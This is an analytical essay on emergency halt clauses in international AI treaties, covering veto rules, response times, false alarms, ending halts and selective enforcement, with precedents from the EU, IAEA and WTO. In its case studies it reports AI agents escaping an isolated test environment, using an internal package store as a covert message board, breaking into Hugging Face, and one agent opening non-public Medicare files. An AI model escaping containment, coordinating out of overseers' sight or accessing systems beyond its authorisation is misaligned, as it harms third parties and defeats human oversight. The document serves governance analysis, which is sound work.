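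The same blog cites the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva as a case where one state can block everything. The Conference has 65 members and hasn't completed a treaty since 1996. MIRI's two-member council has the advantage of being much less likely to deadlock over a third country's quarrel, but its two members are also the two most likely subjects of a halt.

The main argument against the veto is that it fails in the cases an emergency clause exists for, when a powerful state has a dangerous system and doesn't want to stop. Veto holders can also protect their allies, as the record on Israel and Syria shows. States without a veto would live with the danger and have no say, while their own laboratories could be stopped at any time. If an uncontrolled model can cross borders, these states have a much stronger claim to a vote than they would over a purely domestic matter.

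Great powers sometimes join agreements that give them no veto. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which 11 members of the council can let an inspection go ahead even if the other 30 want to stop it. They also sit on the 35-member board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which decides by vote. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to three, although Russia and China voted against. Scher and colleagues say their Executive Council emulates this board, but it does not follow the board's voting rule. Each member also has one vote in the IAEA's General Conference, where some decisions require a two-thirds majority, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA statute* (2026).

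These examples should be discounted somewhat. Russia and China risked little by losing a vote about Iran. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no veto over inspections, but Congress's 1998 law implementing the Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The United States has never had to use this power, because nobody has asked for an inspection.

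Governments seem more willing to be outvoted when losing a vote would do them little harm. The technical unions of the nineteenth century, which dealt with matters like post and telegraphs, adopted majority voting long before political bodies did. For AI, this suggests giving up the veto over fact-finding before the veto over halts. If a council sent inspectors against their wishes, the United States and China would lose some secrets and a few days' work, and they could limit those losses with rules on what the inspectors may see. Either government could still veto a halt, but the other members would already have the inspectors' findings.

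## How fast a halt starts and how it ends

Whatever majority a halt needs, the vote comes late in the process. Somebody first has to notice the danger and report it, and a fact-finder has to examine it. After the vote, somebody has to switch off the machines. A halt prevents the harm only if

detection + reporting + fact-finding + decision + shutdown < time until the harm is done.

Imagine a model in training that will copy itself onto outside computers in ten days. Its developer notices the first signs after three days and takes a day to report them. Testers need a week to confirm the finding, the council votes two days later, and the shutdown takes one more day. The run stops after 14 days, four days too late, even though everyone worked fairly quickly.

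### Stopping first and checking afterwards

A provisional halt puts the shutdown before the fact-finding and the vote. In the example, the run would stop on the fifth day, and the testers could then take the week they need. But a different decision procedure can't shorten the three days the developer needs to notice anything.

How strong should the evidence be before anyone stops a run in this way? Let p be the chance that the danger is real, L the harm that a halt would prevent, and C the cost of a needless halt. Stopping is worthwhile if p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means

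p > C ÷ (C + L).

If missing an emergency is 100 times as bad as a needless thirty-day halt, about a 1% chance of an emergency is enough to justify the halt. For a three-day halt that does a tenth as much harm, 0.1% is enough. So it makes sense to accept weak evidence for a halt of a few days and require much stronger evidence to extend it. The drawback is that at a 1% threshold, as many as 99 halts in 100 could prove needless.

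US federal courts have a similar device, the temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue without hearing the other side. The order lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Applicants other than the US government normally have to put up money to cover the other side's losses if the order was wrong.

The Director-General's emergency power in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the closest equivalent to a restraining order in an AI draft. The Director-General can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

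The article doesn't stop the Director-General from making the same change again on the thirty-first day, and it doesn't require anyone to give the Council findings before it votes. The power also applies only to general limits, so to stop one dangerous run, the Director-General would have to lower a limit for everybody or use the Technical Body's separate power to pause runs, which has no time limit.

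The draft's ordinary complaint procedure is quick for a treaty. A state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough to persuade governments to wait for a ruling before attacking a data centre, but they concede that five days may still be too long. The Council has no deadline for its ruling.

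### Plans made in advance

The treaty Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023 is meant to make shutdowns faster. Each state would have to show that it can quickly detect and stop dangerous development, for example by ending a training run before or just after it crosses the compute cap, or by cutting off customers' access to a model. States would regularly test their plans for doing this. The treaty would also set up a hotline between leaders and a similar channel for developers.

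Regular drills are a good idea, since a government that has never tried to stop a large training run may not know whom to call. But the article sets no target time, and each state tests its own plan without having to show anyone the result. A drill with foreign observers and a time limit would be more convincing.

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the British institute Chatham House, want an AI treaty drafted in advance so that governments don't have to spend months drafting one during a crisis. Their precedent is a US-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of coolants, which was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The AI treaty would have a fixed core and other parts that governments could adapt to the crisis. Crossing one of its agreed "red lines" would trigger procedures such as reporting a threat.

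The plan's automatic triggers are part of domestic law. They would let a government demand data and temporarily restrict an AI system's operation, with courts and transparency rules to guard against misuse.

A text drafted in advance would save time, but governments that wait for a crisis to sign it will already know whose laboratory is to blame. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that using such a text would depend on political will at the time. They also find that crises are more likely to produce lasting rules when they hurt all the major powers equally. An emergency in which one country's laboratory harms another country is much less likely to produce them, yet it is one of the main cases a halt clause is meant for.

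### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could carry out cyberattacks. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai report in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI told them that their reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not say which.

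One warning sign came in May, when agents first communicated unexpectedly through an internal store of software packages, according to OpenAI's technical report. Staff noticed and blocked that access, but agents kept exploiting weaknesses throughout May and June to reach the internet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*. In early July, so many agents were using the store that it broke down. The people in charge of repairing it did not know that agents had been using it as a message board.

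Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company did not yet know which model the attackers had used, or whether it was a hosted model or one that anyone can download. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

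No halt agreement existed, but the dates show when different trigger conditions could have been met.

| Trigger condition | First met | Who could have known then |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a fixed limit | While OpenAI was training the models | OpenAI, and inspectors if it had to declare the run |
| "Worrisome" behaviour | May | OpenAI |
| Ability to get out of an isolated network | By early July | OpenAI, from its own records |
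| Break-in at another company | 11 July | Hugging Face, without knowing whose model it was |
| Break-in traced to a named developer | 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Outside experts report on the facts | 26 August | Everyone |

A halt in May might have prevented the attack. But a report in May would have described agents leaving each other messages in a software store, and I doubt many councils would have stopped a leading developer over that, at least without a rule that made an escape attempt enough to trigger a halt.

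The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, a shorter period than the five days an accused state would have to answer a complaint under MIRI's draft. The danger was public by 16 July, but there was nobody to send a halt order to. A halt that day would have had to cover every developer's agents, including the defenders' own. Hugging Face says it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that an open-weight Chinese model helped end it.

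An order could have named OpenAI from 20 July, but by then it could only have prevented a repeat. A thirty-day halt starting that day would have lapsed on 19 August, one day after OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. The outside reports came out a week after the halt would have lapsed, so the council would have had to vote on an extension without them.

Investigators with a legal right of entry could have started sooner. As late as 24 July, neither company had officially disclosed the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, on an outside assessment. Two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI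 had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their assignment left out the warning signs in May.

The attack also happened during a test. The pause power in MIRI's draft covers training runs, which the draft defines as processes that change a model's parameters, so it would not have applied to these agents. A halt clause needs to cover testing too, even though a fact-finder learns what a model can do by testing it.

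### The Medicare portal

The other case took much longer to become known. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

A trigger based on unauthorised access was met on 18 June. To act on it then, Australia would have had to spot the access in its own records and recognise that it came from an AI agent. A trigger that depended on the developer's report could not have worked before August. OpenAI then took at least ten days, and possibly up to 40, to tell the government. A 24-hour reporting rule like the World Health Organization's would have removed most of that reporting delay, but it would not have shortened the earlier delay between June and August.

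A provisional halt would have made no difference during those first weeks, because nobody who could order one knew there was anything to stop. Stopping a developer's training over some opened files would also have been excessive, and an inquiry would have been better. Two incidents at one company are thin evidence, and the record can't include incidents that nobody noticed. Still, the slow steps in both cases were detection and reporting, which voting rules do not affect.

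### False alarms and who pays for them

A needless halt that idles 100,000 H100 chips for thirty days would have a direct cost of roughly $51 million. This assumes that the chips cost around $3.1 billion in total, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate of about $500,000 for 16, and that they lose their value evenly over five years. Customers who depend on a halted model would also have losses.

The lost time may matter more. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A needless thirty-day halt of all frontier training in the United States would cut that lead by about a seventh, while the same halt in China would lengthen it by a month. The states that vote for a mistaken halt may therefore lose nothing, and one of them may benefit from it.

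Compensation can repair the financial loss. In their notes on moving chips to monitored sites, Scher and colleagues note that the US government can take private property for public purposes if it pays for it. Their article on training provides no compensation for the owner of a paused run. An agreement could require that such owners be compensated from a common fund or by the state that raised the alarm. Charging that state would discourage frivolous complaints from small countries, but a superpower might willingly pay $51 million to delay its rival by a month.

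A narrow order causes losses for fewer people. On 20 July, for example, a council could have stopped the two models from using tools in cyber tests and left OpenAI's other services alone. But if a narrow order covers training, the developer falls behind while its competitors carry on. Halting every comparable run would be fairer between rivals, but a mistaken halt would then cause losses for all of them.

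Automatic expiry limits the damage from a mistaken halt without requiring anyone to admit the error. To keep expiry from becoming a formality, drafters should allow renewal only on new evidence. A developer that expects a halt to lapse in thirty days also has a reason to answer investigators' questions slowly, so drafters have to consider this when they set the period. One solution is to pause the expiry period while the developer withholds access.

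An appeal is the slowest of these remedies. The halt would have to stay in force during the appeal, or every developer would appeal immediately and keep working. Appeals are therefore most useful against long halts. Under MIRI's draft, a state would take its complaint to the Executive Council, whose members may have wanted the halt. A separate panel that ruled within days and published its reasons would be better. Even a ruling that came after the halt had lapsed would help show whether the deciding body was treating countries alike.

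### Ways to end a halt

A halt can end when its time runs out, when a council votes to lift it, when experts approve a restart, or when somebody shows that a stated condition has been met. MIRI's draft uses several of these.

| Measure | Who starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to the limits | The Director-General | Thirty days pass without the Council's approval |
| Pause of a monitored run | The Technical Body | The Body deems the run safe, or a Council member vetoes the pause |
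| Stop of a run above the limits | The state that discovers it | The Technical Body approves a restart |
| Protective Action, such as sabotage | Any party with credible evidence | The coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips or other key assets, or the acting state decides that the threat is over |

Oddly, the draft places its strictest requirements on the state that carries out a Protective Action, which must publish the conditions under which it will end the action and promise to respect them. The Technical Body can pause a training run without telling the developer what would end the pause. Drafters could fix this by requiring every halt order to state the conditions for relaxing it.

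Finke has examined such conditions most closely, although he writes about relaxing a long-term limit on training compute rather than lifting an emergency order. He surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that states criteria for ending the agreement entirely. Their exit terms mainly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. This is partly to be expected, since a ban on biological weapons, for example, is meant to last forever, but it leaves negotiators with few models to copy.

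He proposes four criteria for a good condition:

1. *Accuracy*: it captures whether the risks have really fallen, even when people are trying to manipulate the result.
2. *Verifiability*: everyone can tell when it has been met, from evidence that all the parties trust.
3. *Preservation of sovereignty*: it leaves each state enough control over its own affairs.
4. *Precedent*: something similar has worked in earlier agreements.

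Finke then rates several types of condition. The ratings are his own qualitative judgements.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

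No option does well on every criterion, so the ranking of the criteria matters. Finke puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He assumes that the parties fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from it. For an emergency halt aimed at one country, verifiability should probably rank higher. A government whose laboratory has been halted will want to know exactly what it must show to end the halt, and if the halt is narrow, that condition can be narrow too. After the attack on Hugging Face, the condition could have been that the same agents fail to escape a rebuilt test environment.

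For the long-term limit, Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Because an extension also needs agreement, a state that wanted to remove the limits would apparently only have to keep refusing to agree. Scher and colleagues set no end date, so the limits continue by default, which favours states that want to keep them.

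### Control over the restart

The UN embargo on Iraq shows how much power the second kind of default can give a veto holder. In 1991 the Security Council decided that its ban on Iraqi exports, including oil, would end once it agreed that Iraq had carried out its disarmament obligations. This required a vote, so any permanent member could prolong the ban with a veto. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should be lifted if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. The Council lifted the trade sanctions in May 2003, after the American-led invasion. US investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, so other governments had honest reasons for doubt. But the condition for ending the ban did little to restrain a veto holder with other aims.

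MIRI's draft would also let the United States or China keep the other's stopped run idle after the developer had fixed the problem, because either country could veto the Technical Body's approval for a restart.

A state or company can also interfere with the condition for relaxing the limits. Finke warns that if the condition were an absence of AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one. If it were a global AI project that included a particular country, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out. A fixed end date gives developers a reason to prepare for a burst of training the day after.

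Reversing the default would limit the veto holders' power. The order could lapse as soon as a mixed team of testers confirmed that the developer had met the stated condition, unless a majority of the council voted to continue it for a short, fixed period. Developers would then try to train their models to pass the test, so the testers would have to publish the standard beforehand and keep the individual tasks secret until they had used them.

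## Whether defined triggers and neutral bodies prevent selective use

Drafters like published tests and mixed teams of testers because they want a halt to depend on what a system can do, whoever owns it. The reasoning behind this hope has four premises:

1. States can use a halt selectively only where the agreement leaves somebody discretion.
2. A defined threshold removes discretion over what counts as a danger.
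3. A neutral body removes discretion over whom to examine and whom to find in breach.
4. A finding leads to a halt.

If all four are true, two laboratories with the same results will get the same treatment, whatever country they are in.

The first premise is not true by definition, because a government can refuse to obey a clear order, which takes power but no discretion. Drafters can also write unequal treatment into the rule itself. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep theirs and forbids its other members to acquire any, so even impartial inspectors have to treat China and Brazil differently.

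### The 3% limit

The European Union's limit on government deficits is a good test of whether a numerical trigger can prevent selective use, because few treaty triggers are plainer. A member state's yearly deficit should not exceed 3% of its gross domestic product (GDP). If it does, the Council, made up of member states' ministers, can make recommendations, then give formal notice, and eventually fine the country if it uses the euro.

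Governments supply the statistics, which gives them some room to influence the result. In October 2009 a new Greek government put that year's deficit at about 12.5% of GDP, after its predecessor had forecast 3.7%. But in the best-known dispute over the limit, nobody seriously contested the figures. According to *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, the European Commission, which proposes each step to the Council, reported on Germany's deficit in November 2002 and on France's in April 2003. The Council agreed that both were excessive and set deadlines for action. That autumn the Commission concluded that neither country had done enough and asked the Council to give both formal notice.

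The ministers voted on 25 November 2003, and the proposals failed. Giving notice required two thirds of the weighted votes of the countries that used the euro, excluding the accused country. In Germany's case, that meant 40 of 60 votes. France and Italy had ten votes each, so they could block the proposal with the help of any third country, even Luxembourg. France and Germany faced the same charge, but each could vote on the other's case.

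The Council then adopted "conclusions" that put both procedures on hold, gave the two countries until 2005, and relied on their governments' promises. The Commission sued, and the European Court of Justice annulled the conclusions in *Commission v Council* (2004). The rules allowed the Council to suspend a procedure only if the country was complying, and to rewrite its earlier recommendations only if the Commission made a new proposal. But the court refused to annul the failed votes. It held that when a proposal falls short of its majority, the Council has made no decision that could be annulled.

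Daniel Gros, who directed a think tank in Brussels, told VOA that the Council kept the last word on fines but could not use whatever procedure it wanted. King (2004), in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*, also thought the ruling seemed to leave the Council free to ignore the Commission. A council that failed to order a justified AI halt would be equally protected from court action. The judges noted that no EU rule treated silence after a deadline as a decision, but a halt agreement could include such a rule.

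Giving the two countries more time may have been good economics. The Council argued that growth had turned out worse than expected, and the Commission didn't dispute the economic case. But Portugal, which broke the limit first and had far fewer votes, had raised taxes during a downturn to get back under it.

In 2011 the EU reversed the default for fines under the Stability and Growth Pact. After the Council decides that a country has taken no effective action, the Commission has 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2% of GDP. Under the European Union's *Sanctions in the Corrective Part of the Stability and Growth Pact*, the fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it within ten days. A small coalition can therefore no longer block a fine. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) states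 that the Council's role in sanctions should be limited.

The first real test came in July 2016, when Spain and Portugal had missed their targets. The Commission proposed to cancel both fines, so the Council never had to gather a majority against them. The Delors Institut (2016) noted at the time that no country had ever paid a fine for its deficit. Two months earlier, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had told a French interviewer that France had been getting extra time "because it is France".

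The EU has, however, fined Spain (about €19 million in 2015) and Austria (about €30 million in 2018) for misreporting their statistics. The fines were small, but the charge was easy to judge and left little room for excuses. Under an AI agreement, it may also be easier to punish a state for hiding a training run than for the run itself.

The number did settle what counted as a breach, but the Council still had discretion to judge whether a government had done enough about it. A compute threshold would probably have the same effect. Nobody could deny that a run had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, so the argument would be about whether the developer's safeguards justified an exception.

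### South Korea and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has much of what drafters want in a neutral body, including permanent inspectors and a written agreement with each state it inspects. In 2004 it was examining undeclared nuclear work in South Korea, an American ally, and in Iran, an American adversary.

| | South Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared work | Uranium enrichment and conversion and plutonium separation, between 1982 and 2000 | The same kinds of work, over about 18 years |
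| Scale | About 200 milligrams of enriched uranium | Experiments, plus a plant designed for about 50,000 centrifuges |
| How it came out | The government's own declarations in 2004 | An exile group's disclosure in 2002, then inspections |
| The board's finding | "Serious concern", November 2004 | Non-compliance, September 2005 |
| Security Council | No referral | Referral in February 2006 |

The IAEA's statute requires the 35 governments on its board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. In the South Korean case, the board's chair called the country's failure to report its experiments a serious concern but avoided the term "non-compliance" (IAEA, 2004). Without a finding of non-compliance, the board had no duty to refer the case.

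Critics see the decision not to refer South Korea to the Security Council as a favour to an ally. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that South Koreans had enriched some uranium almost to the level needed for a weapon, and according to Arms Control Today, the country had run a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s. Before the IAEA board met, Reuters (2004) quoted some diplomats who thought the concealment could require a referral. Dawn's *Seoul urges UN not to report it to Council* (2004) reported that Seoul lobbied against a referral and that the IAEA's findings contradicted Seoul's earlier denials.

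The charge of favouritism needs one correction, because some American officials were ready to refer South Korea to the Security Council as a precedent to use against Iran, according to Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009). Britain, France and Germany were then offering to keep Iran out of the Security Council if it suspended enrichment. The article claims that these talks were why the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, saw no need for a report that would support referring South Korea. If so, politics influenced the IAEA's fact-finding as well as its board's decision.

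Others point to real differences between the cases. South Korea itself disclosed the enrichment, in declarations under a stricter inspection agreement it had just brought into force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *South Korea violated NPT over AVLIS research*. The inspectors found no sign of a current weapons programme there. At the same board session, ElBaradei spoke of Iran's "past pattern of concealment" and a "confidence deficit" (*Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*). The board did not refer Iran at that session either. It found Iran in non-compliance the following September, after Iran had resumed converting uranium.

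These differences are a good reason to treat the two countries differently afterwards, but not to answer differently on whether each had broken its agreement, because both had. The board had a milder option, which it had used that March when it found Libya in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council for information only, with praise for its cooperation. Libya's case was graver because it had tried to build a bomb, but the board could have used the same option for South Korea. An AI agreement could require a yes-or-no decision on whether a state broke the rules before anyone discusses what to do about it.

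### A court with no judges

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body was more independent than the IAEA's board because its members were individual judges rather than governments. Its seven judges served four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them heard each appeal. But any member state could veto a judge's appointment or reappointment.

In May 2016 the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge on the WTO's Appellate Body, saying that his rulings had gone beyond what the disputes required. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked all appointments. In December 2019 the number of judges fell below three, so the Appellate Body could no longer hear new appeals, and the last judge's term ended in November 2020. The Biden administration continued to block appointments, although more than 120 members repeatedly asked to start filling the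 seats.

The United States had real complaints about the WTO's Appellate Body. Its judges often missed their 90-day deadline, finished cases after their terms had expired and treated their own earlier rulings almost as binding. Other governments accepted some of this criticism and offered reforms. Still, the United States could stop the whole court because it disliked some of its rulings. Other countries then took advantage of this. In 2022 Indonesia lost a case brought by the EU over its ban on exporting nickel ore. Indonesia suspended the ruling by appealing to the court, which no longer had any judges.

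A neutral body can decide every case fairly and still depend on a powerful state's continued cooperation. Drafters could reduce this dependence by keeping members in office until their successors arrive and by filling seats by lot from an agreed list if governments miss a deadline. Since 2020 the EU, China and other World Trade Organization members have used a substitute appeals procedure among themselves, which the United States hasn't joined.

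### When a council member breaks the rules

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, a complaint goes to the Executive Council if the accused state's answer doesn't settle it. The Council can have the Technical Body compile documents and hold closed technical sessions. If it finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

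Article XII allows actions including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, states should first try milder steps such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state with credible evidence can act before the Council recommends anything, but the Council reviews the action.

Because the Council works by consensus between the United States and China, the outcome depends heavily on who is accused.

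| Event | Can the Council find a violation? | What is left to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| A Brazilian laboratory exceeds the limits | Yes, if the United States and China agree | Everything in Articles XI and XII |
| An American laboratory exceeds them | Only if the United States agrees | China can act alone, at the risk of war |
| The United States sabotages a Brazilian data centre without good reason | Only if the United States agrees | Brazil can complain, but it has promised not to retaliate against "measured" actions |

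Even if the threshold and the inspectors were identical in the first two cases, only Brazil would face an organised penalty. The third case is worse because a small state could be the victim and still have no remedy. Requiring the accused or acting state to abstain wouldn't be enough with two members, because the other member would then decide alone.

Scher and colleagues make the threat of force explicit because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. They also think cheating offers no real advantage, since whoever builds superintelligence first would probably die with everyone else. A government that believed this would need little policing, but one that signed the agreement while only half convinced might still cheat.

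Other proposals have similar problems. Al Ramiah and colleagues model theirs on the nuclear system, in which the IAEA reports violations and the Security Council can respond with sanctions. For AI, they would add penalties such as withdrawing the licences that chips need to run. But the United States and China can each veto Security Council action. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which special hardware in AI chips only verifies compliance. States would punish violations by other means, most likely by ceasing to comply themselves, which would make the world more dangerous for everyone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* does not cover enforcement.

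A more gradual approach may suit unclear cases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a verifier with ambiguous evidence could request clarification, investigate a specific point, then apply more intrusive checks, and only later demand a temporary pause of a chip cluster or impose partial penalties. It also raises the problem of assigning blame, since a violation might come from a cloud provider or its customer, with or without the government's support. A state that wanted to protect its laboratory could describe a national project as one company's mistake and ask for time to investigate.

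If one country breaks a halt, how strongly the others can retaliate depends on who owns the chips. The Korea Times reports that the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU about 5%. If the United States broke a halt and everyone else resumed training in response, it would still have three times as much computing power as the rest combined. If China broke it, the rest would have more than five times as much as China. So the threat to resume training deters China much more than the United States.

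The supply of new chips is less one-sided. In Mint, three Berkeley professors point out that a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines and depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. Cutting off these supplies could eventually hurt even the United States, but a state can keep using the chips it already has for several years, so a cutoff would be too slow for an emergency halt, which has to work within days.

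The professors also argue that states play a repeated game, in which the gain from cheating once may be smaller than the later losses. Let G be the gain, L the loss in each year after the agreement collapses, and δ, between 0 and 1, how much a government values next year compared with this one. Complying pays if

G < L × δ ÷ (1 − δ).

If a government values each year 0.9 times as much as the year before (δ = 0.9), cheating is worthwhile only if it gains more than nine years' worth of losses from punishment. But a government might think there is an 80% chance that cheating would put it too far ahead to be punished. The expected losses then fall by four fifths, so cheating only has to gain more than 1.8 years' worth. Trade agreements rarely face this problem, because no tariff puts a country permanently beyond punishment.

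### Military exemptions

A clear trigger also has no effect at a site the agreement doesn't cover. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence. If a halt clause had a similar exemption, a government could move a halted model from a company's data centre to an air force's and keep training it.

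Scher and colleagues don't exempt military data centres, but Article VII allows lighter monitoring of sensitive sites, with more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. This rule would apply to every state, but it would most help those with many large military data centres. Scher and colleagues admit that unequal checks could weaken the agreement if states see them as unfair. Automated checks can still reveal a lot. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could limit the cables at a military site without reading anything on its computers.

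Nuclear inspections have a similar gap. A state may take nuclear material out of ordinary inspection for a military use other than weapons, such as a submarine reactor. Australia and Brazil have both been negotiating with the IAEA over this exemption. Neither is cheating, and the other parties accepted it decades ago, but it limits what even neutral inspectors can check.

### What the statistics show

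Individual cases can be picked to suit a conclusion, so it helps to look at studies that cover many of them. In *Following the Flag or Following the Charter?*, Kyle Beardsley and Holger Schmidt (2012) examined whether UN involvement in international crises from 1945 to 2002 followed the severity of the crisis or the interests of the Security Council's five permanent members. Both mattered, but measures of severity and of the danger of escalation predicted UN involvement better. They concluded that the UN acts more in line with its official mission than many critics suppose.

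Martin Binder's *The United Nations and the Politics of Selective Humanitarian Intervention* (2017) finds more of a pattern in who escapes strong UN action. He compared the UN's responses to more than 30 humanitarian crises since the end of the Cold War to find which combinations of conditions went with strong or weak action. Strong action tended to need great suffering together with either effects on neighbouring countries or heavy earlier involvement by international organisations. A government with the strength or the allies to resist could often avoid it. His case studies include Bosnia, Darfur, Libya and Syria.

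Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) studies the International Monetary Fund, the World Trade Organization and the EU. Its most detailed data are on IMF loans. Stone argues that powerful states let the formal rules work in ordinary times, because other countries would leave an organisation that always served one member, but override them informally when something important is at stake. The United States, for example, could get easier loan terms for countries it cared about when those countries were in serious trouble.

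Nicole Baerg and Mark Hallerberg (2016) studied the EU's budget rules, which set numerical limits, by comparing the Commission's assessments of national budget plans with the versions the Council adopted. The Council tended to soften the criticism, especially of powerful countries and those with many Eurosceptic voters. In a study of the UN's human rights reviews, Rochelle Terman and Joshua Byun (2022) found that governments criticise friends as well as rivals, but on different subjects. They press rivals on the issues that most threaten a government's hold on power and raise safer ones with friends. Counting the warnings each country received would not reveal this difference.

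These studies measure different things, and most concern broad standards, so they can't show how much a good threshold would have helped. But their findings are fairly consistent. Need explains much of what international bodies do across all cases, while power matters most in the few where a strong state has a lot to lose. With frontier AI, a strong state may have a lot to lose in nearly every case.

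### Whether partial fairness is worth having

Defined triggers and neutral bodies can reduce selective use even if they don't eliminate it. Suppose a rival's dangerous model is twice as likely as an ally's to meet the trigger, twice as likely to lead to a finding once it has, and twice as likely to be stopped after a finding. The rival's model is then eight times as likely to be stopped. A fair threshold and honest inspectors would remove the first two biases and leave a ratio of two to one, which is still unfair but much less so. These reforms don't change the bias at the last step, however, so if that bias is 50 to one, the rival's model would still be 50 times as likely to be stopped.

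Powerful states sometimes give way to a neutral ruling. In November 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against American steel tariffs. The EU was ready to put duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods, and President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs within a month. The ruling alone might not have persuaded him, but it gave the EU legal grounds to retaliate and him a reason to back down. The United States did not give way over its 2018 steel tariffs.

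A published finding can also harm a state even if nobody is allowed to punish it. The Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body whose risk group Wagman chaired, puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey list". Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimated for the IMF that listing reduces capital flows into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. But the task force has never listed the United States, although in 2016 its assessors gave the country their lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies. This suggests that public findings hurt most in states that depend on foreign money. A superpower would probably care more about a finding that frightened its own voters.

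Wagman's standard requires only that states gain more from complying than from cheating, so a rule can meet it without being perfectly fair. Each superpower may accept some risk of an unfair halt at home in return for inspectors in the other's data centres. Smaller states may also prefer a rule that binds both them and their neighbours over having no rule.

An uneven halt can reduce the danger for everyone. If two laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19%. Stopping only one laboratory lowers it to 10%. But if the stopped laboratory's government considers the halt unfair and leaves the agreement, the chance returns to 19%, and the two countries also lose their inspections. An agreement can therefore survive some unfairness, but only as much as its members will tolerate.

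### States without a frontier laboratory

Most governments would be mainly onlookers in a halt agreement, and many already complain about their role in AI governance. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that 128 delegations addressed AI in the UN's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo said developing countries should not be "mere recipients" of standards they had little part in shaping.

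*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects similar statements. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". His worry applies directly to MIRI's draft, which bans large training runs but lets companies keep running the larger models they already have. American and Chinese companies own most of those models, so a Pakistani company could never lawfully catch up by training its own. This would be true even though the rule is neutral in form, and even if inspectors applied it perfectly.

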